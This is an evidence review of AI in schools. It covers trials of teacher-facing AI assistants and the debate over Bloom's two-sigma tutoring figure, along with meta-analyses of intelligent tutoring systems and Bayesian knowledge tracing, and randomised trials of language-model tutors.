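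A panel of science teachers ranked samples of lesson materials without knowing how their colleagues had made them, and found no difference in quality. This evidence is weaker than the evidence that teachers saved time. Poet and Aston point out in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that teachers sent in fewer samples than the researchers had hoped for and probably picked their best work. The trial also did not measure what pupils learned or whether any teacher stayed in the job longer.

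Almost all of these teachers were science specialists, with an average of nine years' experience. Those who felt less sure of their subject saved more time than the rest. This is both encouraging and worrying for a country with many untrained teachers, because they have the most to gain from ready-made explanations but also the most trouble checking them.

Other tools give teachers information about their own classes. A November 2026 evidence update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at SCALE describes several trials of them. Automated feedback on recordings of lessons led American mathematics and science teachers to ask 20% more questions that probe students' thinking, though students did not talk or reason noticeably more. When teachers could get AI summaries of homework results, their students completed more assignments but did not score higher. In South Korea, weekly AI reports to home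 tutors did raise students' performance. It seems easier to change what teachers do than what students learn, which is also true of teacher training without AI.

### When help for teachers harmed their students

The strongest evidence that AI can do harm in teachers' hands comes from Turkey. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, 2026) reports a trial in a chain of private schools there in spring 2025. The final analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12. Because teachers of the same subject often share materials, the researchers randomly assigned whole subject departments either to continue as usual or to get an AI assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

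The researchers adapted the chatbot by connecting it to material from Turkey's official curriculum and giving it ready-made settings for tasks such as planning, feedback and correcting misconceptions. Teachers also got an hour's training, according to *The Classroom AI Reality Check* on the education policy blog publicanpolicy.

After about ten weeks, students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, although nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI. The drop was larger for students whose teachers had used AI heavily before the trial. Average exam scores did not change significantly.

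The average effect masked differences between teachers. Among students of lower-performing teachers, exam scores fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD, according to the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner in *Efficient ≠ Good*. Students of stronger teachers suffered no reliable harm and may have gained slightly. In this trial, AI widened the gap between good and bad teachers that a ministry might have hoped it would narrow.

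The way teachers used the assistant may explain this. About two-thirds of their conversations with it were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, and only 16% concerned help with teaching, such as dealing with misconceptions. The median conversation contained two messages from the teacher, so most teachers probably accepted roughly what it gave them. In *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026), Sungu says that stronger teachers may treat such output as a first draft, while weaker ones may use it as it is. Sungu also suspects that teachers lose their "personal voice" and that lessons become duller. Both ideas are guesses, because the researchers did not watch any lessons or examine the materials.

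The trial has other limits. It measured motivation only at the end, so the comparison assumes that chance made the groups similarly motivated at the start. Many students scored near the top of the exams, which makes differences between good classes hard to detect. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial compared the assistant with whatever teachers would otherwise have done. The harm therefore probably looks smaller than it would in a comparison with teaching without AI.

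The researchers identified "lower-performing teachers" by comparing their students' earlier marks with those of other teachers' students in the same department. A good teacher with a struggling class could therefore count as a weak one. If that happened often, the assistant may have harmed struggling students regardless of how good their teachers were.

The result is still hard to dismiss. The trial was randomised, other people set the exams, and the teachers used the assistant for lesson plans, worksheets and tests, which are the uses that companies advertise.

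### Why the two trials disagree

Tutor CoPilot helped the students of weaker tutors most, while the Turkish assistant harmed the students of weaker teachers. The most obvious difference is what the adults had to check. A tutor can compare three possible replies to one mistake in a few seconds, and knows exactly what the student has just written. Notes for a whole lesson are harder to check, because the teacher has to judge whether they are correct, in a sensible order and suitable for the class, which takes knowledge that a weak teacher lacks.

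The tools also replaced different things. When a tutor would otherwise have typed "Incorrect", almost any thoughtful question is an improvement. The Turkish teachers would otherwise have prepared their own lessons, perhaps not very well, but while thinking about the topic and their students, which is part of how a teacher gets ready to answer questions. A tutor in a text chat also has little personal style to lose, since the student may never meet them again.

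Tutor CoPilot's designers also made many of the decisions that the Turkish assistant left to its users. Their instructions to the model came from experienced teachers, and a tutor who clicked the button got a teaching strategy without asking for one. The Turkish assistant could help with misconceptions too, but teachers had to ask for that help instead of a worksheet, and few did.

Some of the disagreement may come from how learning was measured. Tutor CoPilot's gains were on quizzes taken minutes after the teaching, while the losses in Turkey were on exams at the end of the semester. Neither tool had a significant average effect on broad tests. Walker and colleagues note that no study has isolated which of the differences matters. A direct test would give the same teachers each kind of help in different classes and compare exam results.

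### What this means where teachers are poorly trained

Neither trial took place in a country with a serious shortage of trained teachers. Tutor CoPilot's users were full-time tutors with about two years' experience on average, and the "weak" teachers in Turkey worked in private schools and might count as strong in a rural school in Chad. Teachers who have not mastered the primary syllabus would probably find generated lessons even harder to check, so the harm might be greater where they teach. It might also be smaller, because the lessons that AI replaced would have been worse.

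A ministry cannot predict which of these would happen, but it can choose a tool that does not depend on the teacher's ability to spot errors. Experts could check a fixed set of lessons once, before every school receives them, and the AI could help teachers use those lessons instead of writing new ones. For example, it could list the three mistakes pupils are most likely to make in the next day's lesson and suggest a question to ask about each. This is the closest equivalent to Tutor CoPilot for a teacher who is speaking to sixty children and has no time to click a button when one makes a mistake.

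Where there is no teacher for AI to assist, supporters can still suggest putting an adult without teaching qualifications in the room with good software. Saga's tutors were mostly recent graduates with little teaching experience, and their students learned a great deal. But Saga picked people who were strong in mathematics, trained them for about 100 hours before the school year, and had a supervisor watch them every day. At 24 students per tutor, a secondary school with 480 students would need 20 tutors for mathematics alone, in addition to its teachers.

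## Whether software can match a human tutor

A school that needs 20 tutors for mathematics alone will rarely find them, so people have spent decades writing software that teaches as a tutor does. Judging how well the software works requires a realistic estimate of what human tutors achieve. Bloom's figure of two standard deviations, which Sal Khan and many others have quoted, is several times too high.

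### Where Bloom's figure came from

Bloom, of the University of Chicago, made the claim in his 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem" (sigma is the symbol for a standard deviation). He challenged researchers to find something affordable that worked as well as a tutor. A much-reproduced graph in the essay shows the scores of tutored students as a bell curve centered far above that of an ordinary class.

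In the Education Next article *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, University of Texas public affairs professor Paul von Hippel traced the origins of Bloom's claim that tutoring has an effect of 2 SD. Bloom drew his curves by hand to show what an effect that large would look like, without plotting any data. Nearly all his evidence came from two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. The research summary he cited for his table of effects put the effect of tutoring at only 0.40 SD. Bloom kept that number but described it more narrowly, as the effect of remedial tutoring by other pupils.

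Von Hippel expected little of value in the two dissertations but was surprised by how well Anania and Burke had designed their experiments. They randomly assigned pupils in grades 4, 5 and 8 to one of three kinds of teaching for three weeks. The younger pupils learned probability and the older ones learned map-making.

| Group | Who taught | Feedback and repeat quizzes | Final score compared with ordinary class |
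|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary class | Class teacher | No | – |
| Mastery learning | Class teacher | Yes | About 1.1 SD higher |
| Tutoring | Tutor | Yes | About 2 SD higher |

In Anania's experiment, tutored pupils who scored below 80% on a quiz reviewed what they had missed and took a new quiz. Burke set the cutoff at 90%. This feedback and retesting accounted for roughly half of the 2 SD gain, and a teacher can provide it to a whole class. In the third week, Anania's tutored pupils scored 30 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first, which contradicts Bloom's claim that tutored pupils needed very little of this correction.

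The remaining 0.9 SD is still a large effect, but the design of the experiments favoured tutoring. Anania and Burke chose topics that the pupils had never studied, and the final test covered only those topics. The tutors had special training in how to question and encourage pupils. Burke's tutored pupils also got about an hour more teaching a week than the ordinary class. Three weeks of the same tutoring would very likely have raised scores on a broad mathematics examination by much less.

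Other researchers have almost never found tutoring effects as large as two standard deviations. Von Hippel notes that only one of the 65 studies in a 1982 review found an effect that large, and that none of the 96 in a 2020 review did.

### What human tutors achieve

Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2024), in *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, combined 89 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Their earlier working paper, *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, had estimated it at 0.37. Tutoring worked best when the tutors were teachers or classroom assistants, the pupils were young, and sessions took place during school on at least three days a week.

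The effects of tutoring shrink as programmes grow. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) found an average effect of 0.42 SD across 265 randomised trials from richer countries, but most of the trials tested small programmes.

| Students offered tutoring | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 SD |
| 100–399 | 0.32 SD |
| 400–999 | 0.25 SD |
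| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD |

In American programmes assessed with standardised tests, the most relevant to an American school district, the effect was 0.21 SD for programmes with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for larger ones. The 0.16 figure is rough because only nine trials in the whole collection covered programmes with at least 1,000 students.

Kraft and his co-authors looked for reasons why gains shrink as programmes grow. Larger programmes tend to give each tutor more students and each student less tutoring, and they probably reach more students who have less to gain from it. Recent studies also describe trouble with attendance and with hiring tutors. Part of the decline may come from measuring gains in standard deviations, because small programmes often serve students with similar scores, which makes the same gain look larger. Researchers may also have left some disappointing small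 trials unpublished, but Kraft and his colleagues found mixed evidence of this.

Some very large programmes did even worse. After the pandemic, Britain's National Tutoring Programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 SD and English scores by 0.03 SD among children in Years 3 to 6, and had no effect on those in Years 10 and 11. A state-wide scheme in Victoria, Australia, had no significant effect. In Nashville, where the district found enough tutors and got students to attend, reading scores rose by 0.09 SD but mathematics scores did not rise. These studies were not randomised, so their estimates are less reliable than those from the trials.

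A realistic standard for software is therefore about 0.3 SD, the effect of a typical tutoring programme in a trial, or closer to 0.2 SD, the effect of a programme that reaches many hundreds of students.

### How an intelligent tutoring system works

Before language models, the most serious attempt to meet this standard was the intelligent tutoring system. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, list the traditional parts of such a system. A model of the subject contains the knowledge and rules that an expert uses to solve problems. A model of the student tracks what the student seems to know. A teaching module uses both models to select what help to give, and a screen lets the student enter working as well as answers.

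Cognitive Tutor, which teaches school mathematics, is the best-known example. More than 500,000 students in about 2,600 American schools had used it by 2010, according to Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. It compares each step a student takes with correct steps and with common misconceptions, a process called model tracing. An exchange might go as follows:

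1. The student has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and enters 3x = 25.
2. The program looks for this step among those it expects. Subtracting 5 from both sides would give 3x = 15. Adding 5 to the right-hand side gives 3x = 25, which is on its list of common mistakes.
3. The program marks the step as wrong and offers a hint that someone wrote for this mistake, such as a reminder to do the same thing to both sides.
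4. It lowers its estimate that the student can do this kind of step, and later sets another problem that requires it.

The computer scientist Kurt VanLehn calls the help within a problem the inner loop and the choice of the next problem the outer loop. Simpler practice programs have only an outer loop. A student would solve the equation on paper, enter x = 25/3 and learn that it was wrong, but the program could not locate the mistake.

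### Estimating what a student knows

Many systems estimate a student's knowledge by Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not, and it updates the probability that the student knows it after every answer. The calculation needs four numbers:

- **Prior knowledge, 0.4:** the probability, before the answer, that the student knows the skill.
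- **Slip, 0.1:** the probability that a student who knows the skill gets the answer wrong anyway.
- **Guess, 0.2:** the probability that a student who does not know the skill gets the answer right anyway.
- **Learning rate, 0.15:** the probability that a student who did not know the skill learns it while working on the problem.

Suppose the student answers correctly. The probability of knowing the skill and not slipping is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The probability of not knowing it and guessing right is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The program divides the probability of a correct answer from knowledge by the total probability of a correct answer:

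0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

It then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

0.75 + (0.25 × 0.15) ≈ 0.79

If the student answers wrongly instead, the probability of knowing the skill but slipping is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the probability of not knowing it and failing to guess is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The same two steps give:

0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.48) ≈ 0.08

0.08 + (0.92 × 0.15) ≈ 0.22

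The new estimate becomes the prior for the next problem. Corbett and Anderson treated an estimate of 0.95 as mastery. With these numbers, a student who gets the first two problems right barely reaches that level and can move on, while one who gets the first problem wrong then needs three correct answers in a row.

The estimate is only as accurate as the four numbers used to calculate it. On a true-or-false question, a student who knows nothing has a 0.5 chance of guessing right, so a correct answer should raise the estimate only from 0.4 to about 0.55, before any allowance for learning. A program that still assumed a 0.2 chance of guessing right would raise the estimate too much and move lucky guessers on too early.

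Experts also have to work out the steps of every task in advance, which restricts what such a system can teach. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, contrasts two essay questions. A system can help with "Why is the sky blue?" because an expert can list the points a good answer should include. It can correct only the mechanics of an essay on "Why are the blues popular?" because nobody can predict how a student will argue. These systems are also expensive to write.

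### Three reviews and three answers

VanLehn's 2011 review grouped tutoring by how closely it follows a student's reasoning. Answer-based software responds only to a final answer. Step-based software, such as Cognitive Tutor, responds to each line of working, and substep-based software can also discuss the reasoning behind a line. Most researchers expected students to learn more when tutoring followed their reasoning more closely, with human tutors well ahead at 2 standard deviations (SD) above no tutoring. The table shows the average advantage VanLehn found over teaching the same material without tutoring.

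| Kind of tutoring | Number of comparisons | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software | 165 | 0.31 SD |
| Step-based software | 28 | 0.76 SD |
| Substep-based software | 26 | 0.40 SD |
| Human tutor | 10 | 0.79 SD |

VanLehn concluded that the benefit levels off once a tutor responds to each step. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* applies the idea to physics homework. A student who can call a human tutor should learn about as much as one who uses Andes, a step-based homework program, and both should learn more than a student who only finds out whether the final answer is right. In 2011 VanLehn gave a talk titled *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, followed by the question of how these intelligent tutoring systems can become even better.

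The title overstates the evidence. The figures of 0.76 and 0.79 come from different experiments, with different students and tests. Ten comparisons set human tutors directly against step-based software, and the human tutors did better by an average of 0.21 SD. Only three of the ten differences were statistically reliable, but the direct comparisons are still better evidence than two similar averages. The human average also falls to 0.68 without Anania's experiment, according to Kulik and Fletcher.

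In this review, "no tutoring" means instruction that covers the same content without a tutor, according to VanLehn's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013) quotes. The results therefore provide little evidence about how much software would help a child whom nobody was teaching.

Kulik and Fletcher were even more positive about software. In 50 evaluations comparing an intelligent tutoring system with conventional teaching, the median effect was 0.66 SD. Human tutoring programmes typically raise scores by about 0.4 SD, so Kulik and Fletcher concluded that the software was already more effective than human tutoring.

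The largest effects in their collection exceeded Bloom's. The US Navy trained information-technology technicians with a system called the Digital Tutor and compared them with sailors who took classroom courses about twice as long. The Digital Tutor's students scored 1.97 SD higher in one evaluation and 3.18 SD higher in another. The studies had only 40 and 24 participants, and the tests covered the job the course taught, but they suggest that software can teach a well-defined technical subject extremely well, at least to adults training for a particular job.

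Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper published a much less encouraging review in 2013. They looked only at mathematics in schools and found average effects of 0.01 to 0.09 SD compared with ordinary lessons. Most of these averages were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Why the reviews disagree

The kind of test explains much of the difference. Kulik and Fletcher sorted their 50 evaluations by whether the test was local, meaning that someone had developed it for the course or the study, or standardised:

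| Test | Evaluations | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 38 | 0.73 SD |
| Both kinds | 3 | 0.45 SD |
| Standardised only | 9 | 0.13 SD |

The same split appeared within a single experiment, where an early version of Cognitive Tutor raised scores by 0.99 SD on local tests of problem-solving but by only 0.36 SD on standardised multiple-choice tests.

The two reviews found similar effects on standardised tests of school mathematics. Kulik and Fletcher found an average effect of 0.10 SD in eight evaluations, and Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found 0.02 or 0.03 SD, depending on the method of averaging. These effects are small compared with that of human tutoring.

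Kulik and Fletcher argue that standardised tests can understate the software's benefits, because multiple-choice questions may miss the problem-solving skills it teaches. This is a reasonable defence of Cognitive Tutor, which devotes much of its teaching to problem-solving. But a developer who writes both the lessons and the test can favour the program without meaning to, and children who have to pass a national examination need skills that carry over to questions they haven't practised. Schools need results from both standardised tests and developers' own tests.

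The reviewers also differed in which results they counted. VanLehn took the largest effect from each study, whereas Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper averaged all of a study's results. VanLehn's review included many university students and subjects such as physics. It left out Cognitive Tutor because students using it also had a different textbook and different classroom activities. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper included it, and it supplied about two-thirds of their comparisons with ordinary lessons. They also counted some answer-based programs as intelligent tutoring systems, including several from the American government's trial of reading and mathematics software, which probably lowered their average.

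Kulik and Fletcher's choices tended to raise their estimate. In their main analysis, a study with 24 students counted as much as one with nearly 10,000. Weighting the studies by their precision reduced the average from 0.62 to 0.50 SD. They also excluded trials in which the software failed badly or the school ran the program poorly. This makes sense for finding out what the software can do when it works, but a ministry that buys it for every school would get some of the failures too.

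The comparison condition also explains why VanLehn found smaller effects for substep-based programs than for step-based ones, even though substep-based programs are more sophisticated. In several of those studies, the comparison students read text taken from the program's own explanations or watched recordings of other students using it, so they received much of the same teaching. When Kulik and Fletcher looked only at comparisons with conventional lessons, step-based and substep-based programs did about equally well.

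Longer trials also found smaller effects. In Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's review, programs that ran for less than a school year had an effect of about 0.26 SD in one analysis, while those that ran for a year or more had no effect. Students may have lost interest once the software was familiar. But the longer trials also tended to be larger and more rigorous and to use standardised tests, so the review cannot show that the benefit wore off.

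### Large trials in ordinary schools

The biggest test of Cognitive Tutor began in 2007. John Pane and colleagues at RAND recruited 147 middle and high schools in seven American states, matched them in pairs, and randomly assigned one school in each pair to teach first-year algebra with the program for two years. Those schools got the whole curriculum, which usually meant three lessons a week with a teacher and a textbook and two at the computer. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2014) reports the results on an algebra test that was not designed around the program.

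In the first year, the program had no significant effect in middle or high schools, and the combined estimate that Kulik and Fletcher cite is −0.06 SD. In the second year, with a new group of students, the combined effect was 0.20 SD. Middle and high schools had similar gains, enough to move the median student up about eight percentile points, but only the high-school gain was statistically significant.

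Kulik and Fletcher attribute the improvement to teachers' experience with the program. That would fit the history of Andes, the physics program used at the US Naval Academy. Its effect on examinations was 0.21 SD in the first year there and averaged 0.57 SD in later years. But its developers also added physics problems and fixed many bugs after the first year. A second year does not always help, as the sixth-grade results in the US government's software trial showed.

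ASSISTments, a simpler program, gives feedback and hints on mathematics homework and shows teachers which problems their students got wrong. An early study compared it with paper homework for 28 fifth graders over a week and reported an effect of 0.61 SD. *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (2016), by Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,850 seventh graders in 43 schools in Maine. The gain on a standardised test at the end of the year was 0.18 SD, and students who had started with low scores gained most.

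Maine already gave every seventh grader a laptop to take home, so the trial measured what the program added for children who already had computers. It does not show how much of the effect came from the hints and how much from the reports to teachers, who were also trained to use them. Researchers later repeated the trial in North Carolina. The pandemic cancelled the state test at the end of the year, so they used the next year's test and found that students who had used ASSISTments in seventh grade were still about 0.10 SD ahead. That is about half the effect in Maine, but a good result for a test taken a year after the program ended.

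The most recent large trial took place in England. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) tested Maths-Whizz, which gives primary-school children online lessons that adapt to their answers. The trial covered 10,369 pupils in Years 2 to 5 at 63 schools. Each school used the program with some year groups, chosen at random, and not with others. This made schools easier to recruit, since none had to go without the program, and it meant that differences between schools could not explain the result.

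In a trial commissioned by the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity, teachers encouraged pupils to spend 45 to 60 minutes a week on the Maths-Whizz program in addition to their normal lessons. Pupils with access to the program made one extra month's progress on a standardised mathematics test, and those poor enough to receive free school meals made two. The foundation normally counts 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations as one month and 0.10 to 0.18 as two. The program also slightly increased pupils' enjoyment of mathematics and their confidence in the subject.

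The larger gain for poorer pupils is encouraging because Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper had found signs that low achievers benefited less from tutoring software than other students, or even lost ground. They had only three studies of low achievers, and poor children are not always low achievers, so both findings may be right. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra time spent on mathematics.

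These results are typical of mathematics software. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, put the usual effect in field experiments at 0.05 to 0.20 SD, with larger effects where software replaced especially weak teaching, as Mindspark did in India.

### How close the software came to a human tutor

Comparing an effect for software on one kind of test with an effect for tutors on another exaggerates or hides the gap. The 1982 review that von Hippel cites separated its results for human tutoring by test, and Kulik and Fletcher did the same for software:

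| | Tests written for the course or study | Standardised tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutoring | 0.84 SD | 0.27 SD |
| Intelligent tutoring systems | 0.73 SD | 0.13 SD |

The software's effect was nearly as large as the tutors' on narrow tests, but about half as large on standardised tests. The comparison is rough because the two rows cover different students and subjects, and it may favour the software. According to Kulik and Fletcher, the 1982 review covered programmes in which pupils tutored other pupils, and a trained adult would probably do better.

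Direct comparisons also favour human tutors. VanLehn's ten comparisons put them 0.21 SD ahead of step-based software. Kulik and Fletcher describe another review by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, of college students, in which those who used an intelligent tutoring system scored 0.37 SD higher than those in conventional classes but 0.25 SD lower than those with human tutors. For school mathematics, the only such comparison in the earlier review involved 25 sixth graders at a summer class in Los Angeles. Those who spent part of their time on a program called AnimalWatch improved as much as those who spent all of it with a tutor. However, both groups had a tutor, and with so few children the study could easily have missed a large difference.

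The gap between software and human tutors narrows in large programmes, mostly because human tutoring becomes less effective. The best results for software in ordinary schools, 0.18 SD for ASSISTments and 0.20 SD for Cognitive Tutor in its second year, are about the same as Kraft and colleagues' estimates of 0.16 to 0.21 SD for larger American tutoring programmes. These similar results do not make the software as good as a tutor, because tutoring programmes often serve struggling students for a few hours a week or less, whereas Cognitive Tutor was a full algebra course for whole classes. But even before language models, software may have been a realistic alternative for a school system that could not hire enough good tutors or get students to attend.

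Cognitive Tutor and ASSISTments both relied on a class teacher, and Maths-Whizz added to normal lessons. An early trial of geometry software suggests how much the teacher can matter. Students whose teacher had experience with the program scored 0.96 standard deviations higher than those taught conventionally. He walked around the room while they worked, helped those who were stuck and gave others harder questions. Two teachers who were new to the program treated it as their replacement and marked papers while the students used it. Their students scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than those taught conventionally. Because this comparison involves only three teachers, the difference may have had other causes, but a school with no mathematics teacher would have to use the software much as those two did.

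## What trials of language-model tutors have found

A language-model tutor can respond to reasoning that nobody foresaw. Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 writes, "I took away the 5, then I took away the 3, so x is 12." The tutor can work out that the student may be treating 3x as 3 + x, and ask what 3x would be if x were 2. An answer of 5 instead of 6 would confirm that mistake.

But the student could also type in the equation and ask for the answer. An ordinary chatbot will reply that x is 5, and the student will have a correct homework answer without having practised any algebra.

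A study that Walker and colleagues describe suggests that many students do this. It used records from an adaptive mathematics platform in American schools and colleges. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems written as text, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. On supervised tests, they also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. The study was observational, but any other explanation would have to account for why only one kind of problem changed.

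### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known experiment on this danger took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomly divided 839 students into three groups. In each of four long mathematics lessons, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam on it without any help.

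The groups differed only in the help they had during practice. One had notes and a textbook. Another also had a GPT-4 chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a guided version of GPT-4, instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. The researchers also gave this version the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
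|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 0.19 SD lower |
| Guided GPT-4 | 127% higher | 0.01 SD lower |

The students with plain GPT-4 did much better while they had it and worse after losing access. A loss of 0.19 standard deviations would move the median student down to about the 42nd percentile. Students often asked the chatbot for the answer, which probably explains the loss. They did not believe they had learned less than the others, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

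The guided version avoided the harm. Students who used it more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam than students who had never used AI. A school that looked only at practice scores would have wrongly concluded that the tutor was highly effective. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that students may have lost interest in the tutor once they realised it would not give them answers.

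Access to an ordinary chatbot can improve learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial in which 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the students could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those with access scored 0.28 SD higher than the rest, and a week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead. These differences measure the effect of being given access to AI, which only about 70% of the students with access used. The tests were short, with five multiple-choice questions in the first session.

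The chat logs help explain why these students gained when the Turkish ones lost. Most of the users (61%) worked with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. Students who had AI write for them got better marks for the first essay, but they lost that advantage a week later when they wrote another without AI. This fits the idea that students benefit from explanations but not from being given finished work. The evidence is weak, though, because 9% of the users is probably about seven people, and students who let a chatbot write their essay may have cared less about the subject to begin with.

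Results over a whole university course can differ greatly from those of a 35-minute supervised session. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 30 instructors at an American university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, says the tutor also undermined students' engagement. Differences in marking might account for some of this large fall in grades, because instructors often mark their own students' work and the trial included only 30 instructors.

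Contractor and Reyes make a distinction that may help reconcile the two results. AI can change both how much a student learns in an hour and how many hours the student studies. Their experiment held study time constant, so it measured only the first effect. In an ordinary course, a student who finishes the work sooner can stop studying, and may learn less over a semester even if each hour is more productive.

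### Favourable trials

The most impressive result comes from a Harvard study by Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) tested an AI tutor on 194 students in an introductory physics course. One week, half of the students took a lesson at home with the tutor while the others had the same lesson in class. The next week they swapped. The class was a demanding comparison because students solved problems together with help from instructors. Students still learned about twice as much from the AI lesson, and they typically finished it in 49 minutes, while the class took an hour.

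The tutor used GPT-4, the same model that had harmed learning in Turkey, but here the instructors had written a full solution to every problem, and the tutor took students through each solution one step at a time. Students were tested immediately after the lesson, and only on that lesson. Some of the gain may have come from letting students work at their own pace, which programmed instruction also did in the 1950s. The experiment covered only two lessons, in a course that Harvard students wanted to pass. It shows that a well-prepared AI lesson can beat a good class, but nobody knows whether the same students would have kept studying this way, alone in the evenings, for a whole semester.

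Schoolchildren in England also scored higher on a test after using an AI tutor in a short trial. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested Medly, which has students practise writing extended answers to science exam questions and marks their answers against the exam boards' criteria. For four weeks, students aged about 13 to 15 either did a half-hour Medly activity each week or spent the half-hour revising the same topic however they liked. The Medly group then averaged 13.95 out of 35 on a test and the other group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 SD. Students poor enough to receive free school meals seem to have benefited about as much as the rest.

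Both groups had the same amount of time, so extra time does not explain the gain. However, 929 students took the first test and only 644 took the second, and more of the comparison group dropped out. Researchers wrote the test, and it was close to what students practise on Medly. AI marked the answers before teachers checked them, so students who had spent a month learning to score well with one AI marker may have had an advantage with another. Harrison and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

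Walker and colleagues describe a much longer trial in Taiwan, in which Chung and colleagues (2026) followed 770 high-school students through a five-month Python programming course. All the students used the same GPT-4o tutor. For half of them, the software chose each next problem based on signs of how the student was learning. The rest got the problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. Students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher on a certification exam taken without AI. Beginners and students at lower-ranked schools gained most.

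Students in both groups had the AI tutor, so this result is not evidence that AI tutors work, although people sometimes cite it that way. It shows the value of choosing problems well, the part of tutoring that VanLehn calls the outer loop and that older software already attempted. The students with the adaptive order seem to have gained because they were more engaged, since neither the number of problems nor their difficulty explained the result. Lasting gains on unaided exams are rare in this research, and this one came from the order of the problems, which most students would never notice.

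### Comparisons with human tutors

Eedi, a British company, runs a mathematics platform on which students answer multiple-choice questions. Each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception, so a student's wrong answer usually shows why they went wrong. Eedi and Google tested an AI tutor in two trials.

The first trial, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), ran in five schools in May and June 2025 with 165 students. When students made a mistake on the platform, some got a pre-written hint and the others entered a text chat. Each chat was randomly assigned to an expert human tutor or to Google's LearnLM model, with a human tutor vetting every message the model wrote.

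| | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on a second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Got a question on the topic right eventually | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

The first two measures come so soon after the chat that a student could succeed by remembering what the tutor had just said. The question on the next topic is a better test of learning. The AI did best on that question, but its lead over human tutors was uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 percentage points behind to 12.4 points ahead.

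Bibi Groot of Eedi suspects that the AI did well because it made students reason about their own mistakes, whereas the human tutors quickly found the misconception and fixed it, according to Eedi's *AI in education 7 five things I learned*. But the AI could push this questioning too far. The most common reason tutors edited its messages (44.3% of edits) was to adjust the pace before the student became exasperated. One tutor described students who had understood the point and wanted to leave while the AI kept asking how they knew. The reviewers found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages, so supervision may have helped more with students' patience than with their mathematics.

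Because the same student could be tutored by a person one day and the AI the next, the trial could not show whether the benefits added up over time. Eedi called the findings "signposts, not conclusions" in *Launched*, its announcement of a second trial.

That trial was seven times larger and kept each student in one group throughout. It ran in ten schools from April to July 2026, with 1,179 students. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports the results. Once a week, students used the platform for a 30-to-35-minute lesson with a teacher in the room. When they made a mistake, they got one of four kinds of help, depending on their group: videos and practice questions, a human tutor, a supervised AI tutor, or a supervised AI tutor with a summary of their past mistakes and work habits.

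Students answered 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions correctly after any of the three kinds of tutoring, compared with 43% after the videos and practice questions. The AI again matched expert human tutors, and having more information about the student made little difference. Groot thinks the extra information added little because the AI already had information on which misconception lay behind each wrong answer.

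None of this showed up on Star Maths, a standardised test that 916 of the students took before and after the trial. Students with an AI tutor scored about the same as those with no tutor. Students with human tutors scored slightly lower, possibly because they covered less material in more depth.

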